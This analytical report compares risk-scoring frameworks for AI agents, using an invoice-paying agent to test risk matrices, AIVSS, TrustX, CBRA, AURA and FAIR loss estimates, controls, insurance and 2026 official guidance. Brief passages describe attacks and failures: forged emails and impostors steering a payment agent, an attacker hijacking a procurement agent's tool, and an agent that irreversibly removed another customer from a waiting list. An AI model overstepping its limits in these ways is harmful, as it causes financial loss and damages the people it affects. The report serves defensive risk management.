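The best-known criticism of this kind of arithmetic is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. A risk matrix is a grid that turns a likelihood rating and an impact rating into a priority, as many risk registers do. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also found that a matrix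 can do worse than choosing at random when frequent events tend to be small and rare ones large.

Payments often follow that pattern. In the register entries for the accounts-payable agent, overpaying a misread invoice scored 2 for impact and 4 for likelihood, while an impostor giving orders to the payment service scored 4 and 2, so both products are 8. Suppose overpayments happen once a month and cost €500 each after refunds, while the impostor has a 5% chance each year of stealing €900,000. The expected loss from the impostor is then €45,000 a year, 7.5 times the €6,000 from overpayments. If the company raised the overpayment's likelihood score to 5, its product would be 10. Under the rule GovTech Singapore used for its fact-checking system, which kept only risks with products above 9, the company would then keep the overpayment and drop the impostor.

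Cox's results show what can go wrong with a matrix, but how often it does depends on the company's risks. A better threshold also helps. The GovTech framework's suggested rule for finance keeps every risk with an impact of at least 4, so it would keep the impostor without multiplying any scores.

### Whether two assessors would agree

Even a perfect formula is of little use if its result depends on who fills in the form. None of the six methods has a published test of whether assessors agree, so the nearest evidence concerns CVSS, which supplies the starting point for AIVSS. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several parts of the score inconsistently, even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 of the users scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings.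 Two colleagues will probably disagree with each other at least as often as one person disagrees with their own earlier ratings.

That study used an earlier version of CVSS than the one AIVSS requires, and the newer version may be more consistent. AIVSS also narrows differences between assessors' CVSS scores. If two assessors gave the accounts-payable agent's flaw CVSS scores of 6.0 and 8.0 but agreed on the agentic factors, its AIVSS scores would be 7.9 and 9.0. That gap is about half as wide, but one assessor would report a high severity and the other a critical one.

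Raters can also disagree about the ten agentic factors, because OWASP applies some of them loosely in its own examples. Persistence is supposed to mean memory, but OWASP rates it by how long hidden malicious code stays installed in the supply chain example, and by how long gaps in the logs last in the untraceability example. For self-modification, OWASP gives a public relations agent a 1 only because it retrieves information from a poisoned database. By that reading, the accounts-payable agent, which keeps notes about suppliers, might also deserve a 1 instead of a 0, and its flaw would then score 8.7.

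Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users of the TrustX classification may interpret its dimensions differently and reach different results. For example, they rate their transaction agent "read-only or advisory", although such agents execute payments. They also say it uses account history retained across sessions, but give it a 2 for persistence, which means memory within a session. Correcting the persistence rating alone would change the agent's classification to high-risk.

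Their ratings match this report's ratings of the accounts-payable agent on only four of the twelve dimensions. Their ratings describe a typical agent and this report's describe a particular one, so this isn't a fair test of agreement. But a company that asked two departments to score "a payments agent" from a short description could easily get ratings that differ as much.

Because any 3 means high risk, such differences matter more for some agents than for others. Suppose an agent should get no 3s, but an assessor wrongly gives one 5% of the time on each dimension. Across twelve dimensions, 46% of such agents would get at least one wrong 3 and end up in the top tier. An agent that should get four 3s, like the accounts-payable agent, would leave the top tier only if the assessor missed all four. Mistakes therefore mostly move agents up, which is safer than moving them down but puts many agents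 in the top tier that don't belong there.

The limited evidence on agents themselves is also discouraging. The researchers who rated AutoGen applications agreed poorly on what actions each application could take. Ratings of permissions, tools and action authority all depend on that judgement.

Using a language model as the assessor, as AURA does, may make ratings more consistent, since a company can have the same model assess every agent with the same instructions. But the model can also repeat the same mistake in every assessment. Satta Chiris and Mishra quote a warning by the researchers Clarke and Dietz that a fully automated evaluation ends with a language model "assessing its own assessments". Two models may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a rating is right than agreement between people who work independently. A company could have a clerk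 and a model score the same 100 payments separately, then examine the ones they scored differently.

### How much the chosen constants matter

Every formula contains numbers that somebody picked, and other reasonable choices might have given different results. Narayanan and Nagaraj call the cap of 20 on their tool score "a design parameter chosen for our simulation study" and expect real users to adjust it. OWASP describes the 0.67 for strong mitigation as a consensus among the framework's designers.

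For the accounts-payable agent, most of them would not. The table changes one constant at a time and keeps the Degree of Autonomy cut-offs at the same percentages of the maximum score, except in the row that changes a cut-off.

| Constant | Chosen value | Values that leave the agent's result unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of Autonomy, weight on impact × autonomy | 0.6 | Any from 0 to 1 (tier 2) |
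| Degree of Autonomy, cap on the tool score | 20 | Any up to 53 (tier 2) |
| Degree of Autonomy, cut-off for tier 2 | 40% of the maximum | Any up to 54% (tier 2) |
| AIVSS, factor for strong mitigation | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.82 (medium) |
| AIVSS, factor for partial mitigation | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1 (high) |

Only the last constant is close to a threshold, since changing it to 0.82 would make the flaw medium. AURA is more sensitive, because the company could make the €4,900 payment medium or high by choosing the weights. It couldn't make the payment low, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the scores that go into it, which here is 40 to 90.

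The weight of 0.6 also matters little for other agents. All 17 agents in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated bank keep their tiers at any weight from 0.5 to 1. At a weight of 1, the formula leaves out the tool score, so this bank could drop that score, rescale the cut-offs and get the same tiers. Setting the tool scores to zero without rescaling lowers seven agents by a tier, as shown earlier. The cut-offs matter more, since raising them from 40% and 75% of the maximum to 45% and 80% would move four agents down a tier, including the one that reports the bank's capital.

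The assessor's judgements matter most. Lowering the accounts-payable agent's autonomy rating from 4 to 2 puts it in tier 3, which no choice of weight can do. In AIVSS, the flaw can be high or medium depending on where the assessor counts the clerk's approval. A company with limited time should therefore spend more of it on agreeing how to rate its agents than on deciding whether a weight should be 0.6 or 0.55.

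### Whether high scores come before losses

A score with arbitrary constants could still be useful if the agents it ranked highest later caused the most harm. No published study appears to have compared any of these six scores with later incidents or losses. Satta Chiris and Mishra themselves write that the field lacks an "empirically validated framework" for assessing agents in use.

OWASP cites a December 2025 survey in which contributors to the project ranked its ten core risks by severity. It calls the results "an external validation signal", but the respondents helped build the framework. The results don't clearly support the scores either. Contributors ranked goal and instruction manipulation near the top, but OWASP's worked example of that risk has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, but the example of that risk scores 9.4. Each example covers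 only one invented case, so the mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong. But the experts' rankings are too uncertain to validate the scores, because the same document also lists the ten risks in what it describes as descending order of expert-assessed severity, with goal manipulation last.

OWASP also observes that the average rankings were close together, with a spread of only 31% of the possible range, and takes this as support for a score with many weighted factors. The narrow spread could also reflect disagreement among the experts, because one person's high rank cancels another's low one in the average. However, the ten factors in AIVSS all have the same weight.

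Adversa AI's ranking of commercial agents uses more real-world data but has a similar gap. The company scores each agent's attack surface, blast radius and defences from vendors' documents, published flaws and independent research. It says that the ranking is not a hands-on test and covers only the default settings, so a product's score would stay the same if a customer turned on approval for every payment. Its description of the method reports no comparison with incidents. A comparison with known flaws would prove little, because those flaws already count towards the scores. The company also sells security services, so it has an interest in buyers worrying about agents. Its figures are a reasonable summary of what vendors disclose, but they don't show which agents are likely to cause losses.

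CVSS has a longer history, and a poor record of predicting attacks. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar ones that they had not. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was about as effective as picking flaws at random. Whether someone had demonstrated an attack was a much better guide. CVSS is meant to measure severity, and it may do that well even if it doesn't predict attacks. But AIVSS gives little weight to whether an attack has been demonstrated. If nobody had ever demonstrated an attack on the accounts-payable agent's flaw, the flaw's score would fall only from 8.5 to 7.8, which is still high.

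CBRA needs a different test because it focuses more on how bad the worst outcome would be than on how likely it is. High CBRA scores should therefore be associated with larger losses when something goes wrong, but not necessarily with more frequent incidents.

A single company would struggle to run such a test on whole agents. Suppose it has 50 agents, and the ten it puts in the top tier each have a 20% chance of causing an incident in a given year, compared with 5% for the rest. It should expect two incidents in each group, and there is an 11% chance that the top tier will have none. Companies would have to pool their records over several years. They would also have to record the controls on each agent, because a high score usually leads to closer supervision. If the supervision worked, the highest-scoring agents might have the fewest incidents, which would make an accurate score look useless.

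Single payments are much easier to study. The accounts-payable agent makes about 50,000 a year. Suppose 50 are fraudulent, and 2,500 payments, including 40 of the frauds, have an AURA score of 60 or more. A clerk who reviewed that 5% of payments could have stopped up to 80% of the frauds, while a random 5% would have contained two or three. These figures are invented, but any company with a year of payment records could calculate its own.

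### What a rough ranking is good for

The scores can still help a security team decide what to examine first, even if they don't measure risk exactly. Suppose five of a company's 50 agents have serious weaknesses, and the team has time to examine ten. Picking at random would find one of the five on average. A score that put four of the five in its top ten would be very valuable, even if a score of 36 didn't mean twice the risk of 18. Wunder and colleagues surveyed users of CVSS and found that most knew about its problems but still considered it useful.

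This is a good argument for using a score to direct scrutiny, but it doesn't justify telling the board that a new approval rule has cut risk by 61%. The argument also holds only if the ranking is better than one the team could make without a formula. The team might find the same four agents in an afternoon by asking a single question, such as whether an agent can make an irreversible payment without approval. A company could try both the formula and the question on agents it has already examined in depth, and keep the formula only if it finds more of the serious weaknesses.

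The other benefit, which doesn't depend on the ranking, is that filling in any of these forms requires the company to decide whether its payments are reversible, what its agent remembers and whether the clerk's approval is a real check. People who disagree about the total can then find the rating they disagree about. Readers can correct the mistakes in the TrustX and CBRA examples only because Liu et al. and the Cloud Security Alliance published the separate ratings. If a company files only the final score, or only the word "medium", its mistakes are much harder to find.

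## From a score to money, controls and approval

A finance director deciding whether to approve the accounts-payable agent will want to know how much money it might lose. The director can work this out from even a rough estimate of how often losses happen and how large they are, but not from a score of 36 or a place in tier 2.

### Estimating losses with FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for putting security risks in money terms. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies it to AI agents, using this formula:

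risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

Frequency is the number of losses in a year. For attacks, analysts can split it into the number of attempts and the share that succeed, which FAIR calls vulnerability. If the company received 50 forged invoices a year and the agent paid 10% of them, the frequency would be five. Magnitude is the cost of each loss, including secondary costs such as damage to the company's reputation.

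The accounts-payable agent makes about 50,000 payments in a year of 250 working days. The ranges below are invented and leave out secondary costs.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 1 in 10,000 payments | 1 in 1,000 payments | 10 |
| Loss per error, before recovery | €200 | €5,000 | 25 |
| Share the company never recovers | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Annual loss | €100 | €100,000 | 1,000 |

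The low figure is 5 errors × €200 × 10%, and the high one is 50 errors × €5,000 × 40%. Each requires all three inputs to be at their extremes at once, which is unlikely.

A simulation gives a better idea of the likely results. Software picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The company has to decide how likely the software is to pick each value. If every value in a range is equally likely, the average annual loss is about €17,900, partly because more than half of the simulated error rates are above 5 in 10,000. If each doubling is equally likely, so that a rate between 1 and 2 in 10,000 comes up as often as one between 2 and 4, the average is about €6,300.

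The second approach usually makes more sense when nobody knows an input to within a factor of ten. It gives a loss below about €3,200 in half of the simulated years and between €430 and €23,300 in 90% of them. The loss exceeds €50,000 in only about one year in 200. But the choice of approach nearly tripled the average without any new evidence about the agent, so a company that reports a simulated figure should also report how it chose the values.

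### Which input matters most

Loss per error has the widest range, so it contributes most to the uncertainty. It may also be the easiest to narrow. A single error might cost from €200 to €5,000, but the annual total depends on the average, which the company can estimate from past payment mistakes. If the costs of those mistakes were spread evenly across the range, the average would be €2,600, and the annual loss would be between €1,300 and €52,000.

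The error rate would then be the main source of uncertainty, and estimating it more precisely takes a lot of testing. If 10,000 independent test payments produced five harmful errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.6 to 11.7 errors per 10,000 payments, hardly better than the original guess. Twenty errors in 40,000 tests would narrow the interval to between 3.1 and 7.7 errors per 10,000, and the estimated annual loss to between about €4,000 and €40,000.

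At the prices Jha and colleagues paid for their test runs, 40,000 tests would cost $7,200 to $95,200, possibly more than the agent would lose in a year. The company could instead run a few thousand tests to rule out a very high error rate, then count mistakes in the agent's live payments, which total 40,000 over 200 working days. Suppliers' statements would reveal many of the errors, although an overpaid supplier might not mention it.

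The estimate so far treats errors as separate events and leaves out the possibility that one fault affects every payment in a day. If all 200 of a day's payments went wrong at the €5,000 limit, the company would lose €1 million before recovery and €100,000 to €400,000 after it. One such day every 50 years would add an average of €2,000 to €8,000 a year. The company should estimate this scenario separately, because the average doesn't show that it would lose nothing from such a fault in most years and a great deal in one.

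### A mistake in a published estimate

The FAIR Institute's main example is an agent that checks 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. The institute assumes that 0.5% of the checks lead to a badly worded legal threat, each costing $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. It estimates the annual loss at $6 million to $12 million.

But 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 emails a day, and the article uses 2.5 a week. Even the weekly figure gives 130 emails a year and a loss of $6.5 million to $32.5 million. With the daily figure and a five-day week, the loss would be five times as high. The article also assumes that every bad email leads to a large loss, although FAIR has a separate step for estimating how many do. If only one in 100 led to a claim, the loss would be one-hundredth as large.

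In the article, the institute's imaginary adviser then tells the board that controls costing $80,000 would bring a nearly 150-fold return. A board might find that figure more convincing than a score of 36 out of 81, though the arithmetic behind it is weaker. FAIR's advantage is that anyone can later check its inputs against real events, which is impossible with an autonomy score of 3.

### Choosing a control for the accounts-payable agent

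An estimate in euros also lets the company compare the cost of a control with the losses it prevents. Suppose the agent makes 25 harmful errors a year, which is within the ranges used above.

| Error | Number a year | Average loss | Recovered | Never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster | 5 | €4,000 | 60% | €8,000 |
| Overpayment or duplicate payment to a real supplier | 20 | €1,500 | 85% | €4,500 |
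| Total | 25 | €2,000 | 75% | €12,500 |

The company is considering three changes: limiting the agent's permissions to paying bank accounts that staff have checked, lowering the approval limit to €1,000, or having a clerk approve every payment. In this example, staff time costs €40 an hour, checking an account takes ten minutes, and there are 600 new or changed accounts a year. Reviewing a payment takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. Payments above €1,000 make up 30% of the total but account for €11,000 of the losses.

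| Option | Staff cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | €0 | €12,500 | €12,500 |
| Narrower permissions | €4,000 | €4,500 | €8,500 |
| Limit of €1,000 | €20,000 | €3,700 | €23,700 |
| Approval of every payment | €66,700 | €2,500 | €69,200 |

Narrower permissions are the only option that saves money here. The figure is based on the account checks stopping every fraud, but if they missed one of the five, the total would still be only €10,100. The company would also have to remove the agent's old right to edit the supplier list. Otherwise, a forged email could lead the agent to add a fraudster's account to the list.

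Approving every action would pay for itself only if the agent would otherwise cause losses of more than about €83,000 a year. But it halves the agent's CBRA score, while narrower permissions might leave the score unchanged.

The lower limit would also reduce the maximum the agent could pay out without review on an ordinary day, which the table doesn't show. A ceiling on the day's total could have a similar effect and take much less staff time. IMDA describes a payroll agent with such a ceiling at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources authorises a maximum total, set at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond it. The accounts-payable agent could have a daily ceiling based on the invoices due, plus a margin. Combined with bank account checks, that would protect the company against both ordinary fraud and the rare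 disastrous day.

### What insurers and certifiers ask for

Insurers need to know the frequency and size of losses to set a premium, but there seems to be no public record yet of how many agents companies run, how often those agents cause losses, and how much the losses cost. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure covers much more than agents and doesn't account for how many systems were in use, so a company can't calculate an annual loss rate from it. The report also found large gaps in what standard insurance policies cover.

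Without loss records, some insurers look at controls and test results. AIUC, a start-up that launched in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies should test agents, as they do cars. The assurance company LRQA reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, insured its voice agents through AIUC-1 certification.

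The certificate applies to particular agents in particular uses, as Schellman, another auditor, explains. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and societal risks. An unofficial summary by Open Cybersecurity gives examples of the accountability requirements:

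- written plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and invented information
- a policy on who approves changes
- logs of inputs and outputs that nobody can alter unnoticed
- telling people that they are dealing with an AI system

Certification combines an audit with technical tests. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the audit as covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to LRQA, certified companies also put their agents through thousands of simulated attacks every quarter.

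This is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but it doesn't provide the error rate needed to estimate losses. Even 3,000 independent simulations without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, the top of the range assumed for the accounts-payable agent. The simulations also test attacks, while most of the agent's mistakes would come from genuine invoices. An insurer can still use the certificate to decide whom to cover, and cap the payout to limit its own loss.

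### Turning a tier into obligations

A tier has no effect until the company assigns duties to it. The Cloud Security Alliance links the three CBRA tiers to its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance measures. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 areas and a questionnaire of 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*. A company identifies its AI systems, selects the controls that apply to its role, implements them and checks them with the questionnaire.

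The CBRA paper predates this version and refers to "240+" controls. In condensed form, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests the following:

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | A core subset | Most of them; 150 in one example | All relevant ones; all 240+ in the same example |
| Testing | Basic checks that outputs are reasonable | Tests against attacks, with controlled model updates | Rigorous attack testing and continuous evaluation |
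| Audit | Periodic review by management | Thorough internal checks, with outside review useful | Independent audit at least once a year |
| When something fails | Basic security measures | A response plan for AI incidents | A way for people to override the system, plus fallback and recovery plans |

CBRA puts the accounts-payable agent in the medium tier, while the TrustX classification puts it in the high tier. If the company followed the example, the choice of scoring method would determine whether it needed about 150 controls or nearly 100 more. The number of controls is also a poor measure of protection. The example counts every bias control among the 150, but these would do little for an agent that pays invoices. A ceiling on daily payments, however, could prevent a loss of several hundred thousand euros. The company should start with the controls that address its largest estimated losses,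 then use the matrix to check for anything it has missed.

The tier can also determine who approves an agent. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD rates its agents on five levels of agency, taking account of permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, and those at the middle levels get an AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the company's technical architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD won't enable the highest levels until software can enforce its policies while the agents run. The same requirement makes sense for agents that make payments, because a senior manager's prior approval can't stop a bad transfer out of hours.

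Approval also needs an end date. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends rescoring a system when its contract comes up for renewal and after any material change. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes such as refining a prompt, and possibly a full one for a new model or more autonomy. But adding just five words to the accounts-payable agent's instructions, "pay urgent invoices without delay", could lead it to skip an approval. A company could let each approval lapse after a year, or sooner for its riskiest agents, so that an agent stops running if nobody renews its approval.

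### What official guidance asks for

Four sets of official guidance from 2026 are relevant to a company with an agent like this. They call for judgements about what an agent can do and for evidence that its controls work, but none calls for an overall risk score or an estimate of annual losses.

Singapore's framework comes closest to a scoring method, though it has no formula for combining its likelihood and impact factors. IMDA expanded it in version 1.5 in May and updated it on 5 June. Version 1.5 added system complexity and reliance on agents from outside suppliers as likelihood factors. The framework suggests human approval for irreversible actions, including payments, but also describes agents that need approval only above a set amount, so the company's €5,000 rule is compatible with it. If the approver can't be reached, the agent should not act.

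IMDA's framework recommends measuring how people supervise agents by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. These figures could help reveal a clerk who approves payments without reading them.

The strictest advice comes from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the US agency CISA. Their *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Organisations should classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval before any high-impact action. People, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. The agencies also recommend lowering an agent's "trust" score when it behaves unusually, but they don't explain how to calculate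 one.

Taken literally, the advice might rule out the accounts-payable agent. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and the organisation checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's own identity.

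The agencies don't say how large a payment has to be before it stops being low-risk. The company could argue that narrow permissions, checked accounts and a firm daily limit make its agent different from the one in the scenario. But it would have to make that case explicitly, because the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its warning in August after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request and could not undo the change.

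In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its standards for AI agents. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose three priorities, according to ExecutiveGov, are industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked the public about methods for assessing agents. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by June NIST was drafting adaptations of its existing security controls for AI. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this work isn't binding but that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and buyers. A company that records its agents' identities and permissions now will probably have less to change later.

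US banks have the least specific instructions. The footnote that excludes agentic AI from SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, leaves controls for anything outside the guidance to each bank's own risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. In July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described a request for information on generative and agentic AI as still planned.

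A bank could still apply one of the guidance's methods to its agents. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. For a payment agent, the bank would count the bad payments and the money recovered each month, and replace the assumed ranges in the loss estimate with its own figures.
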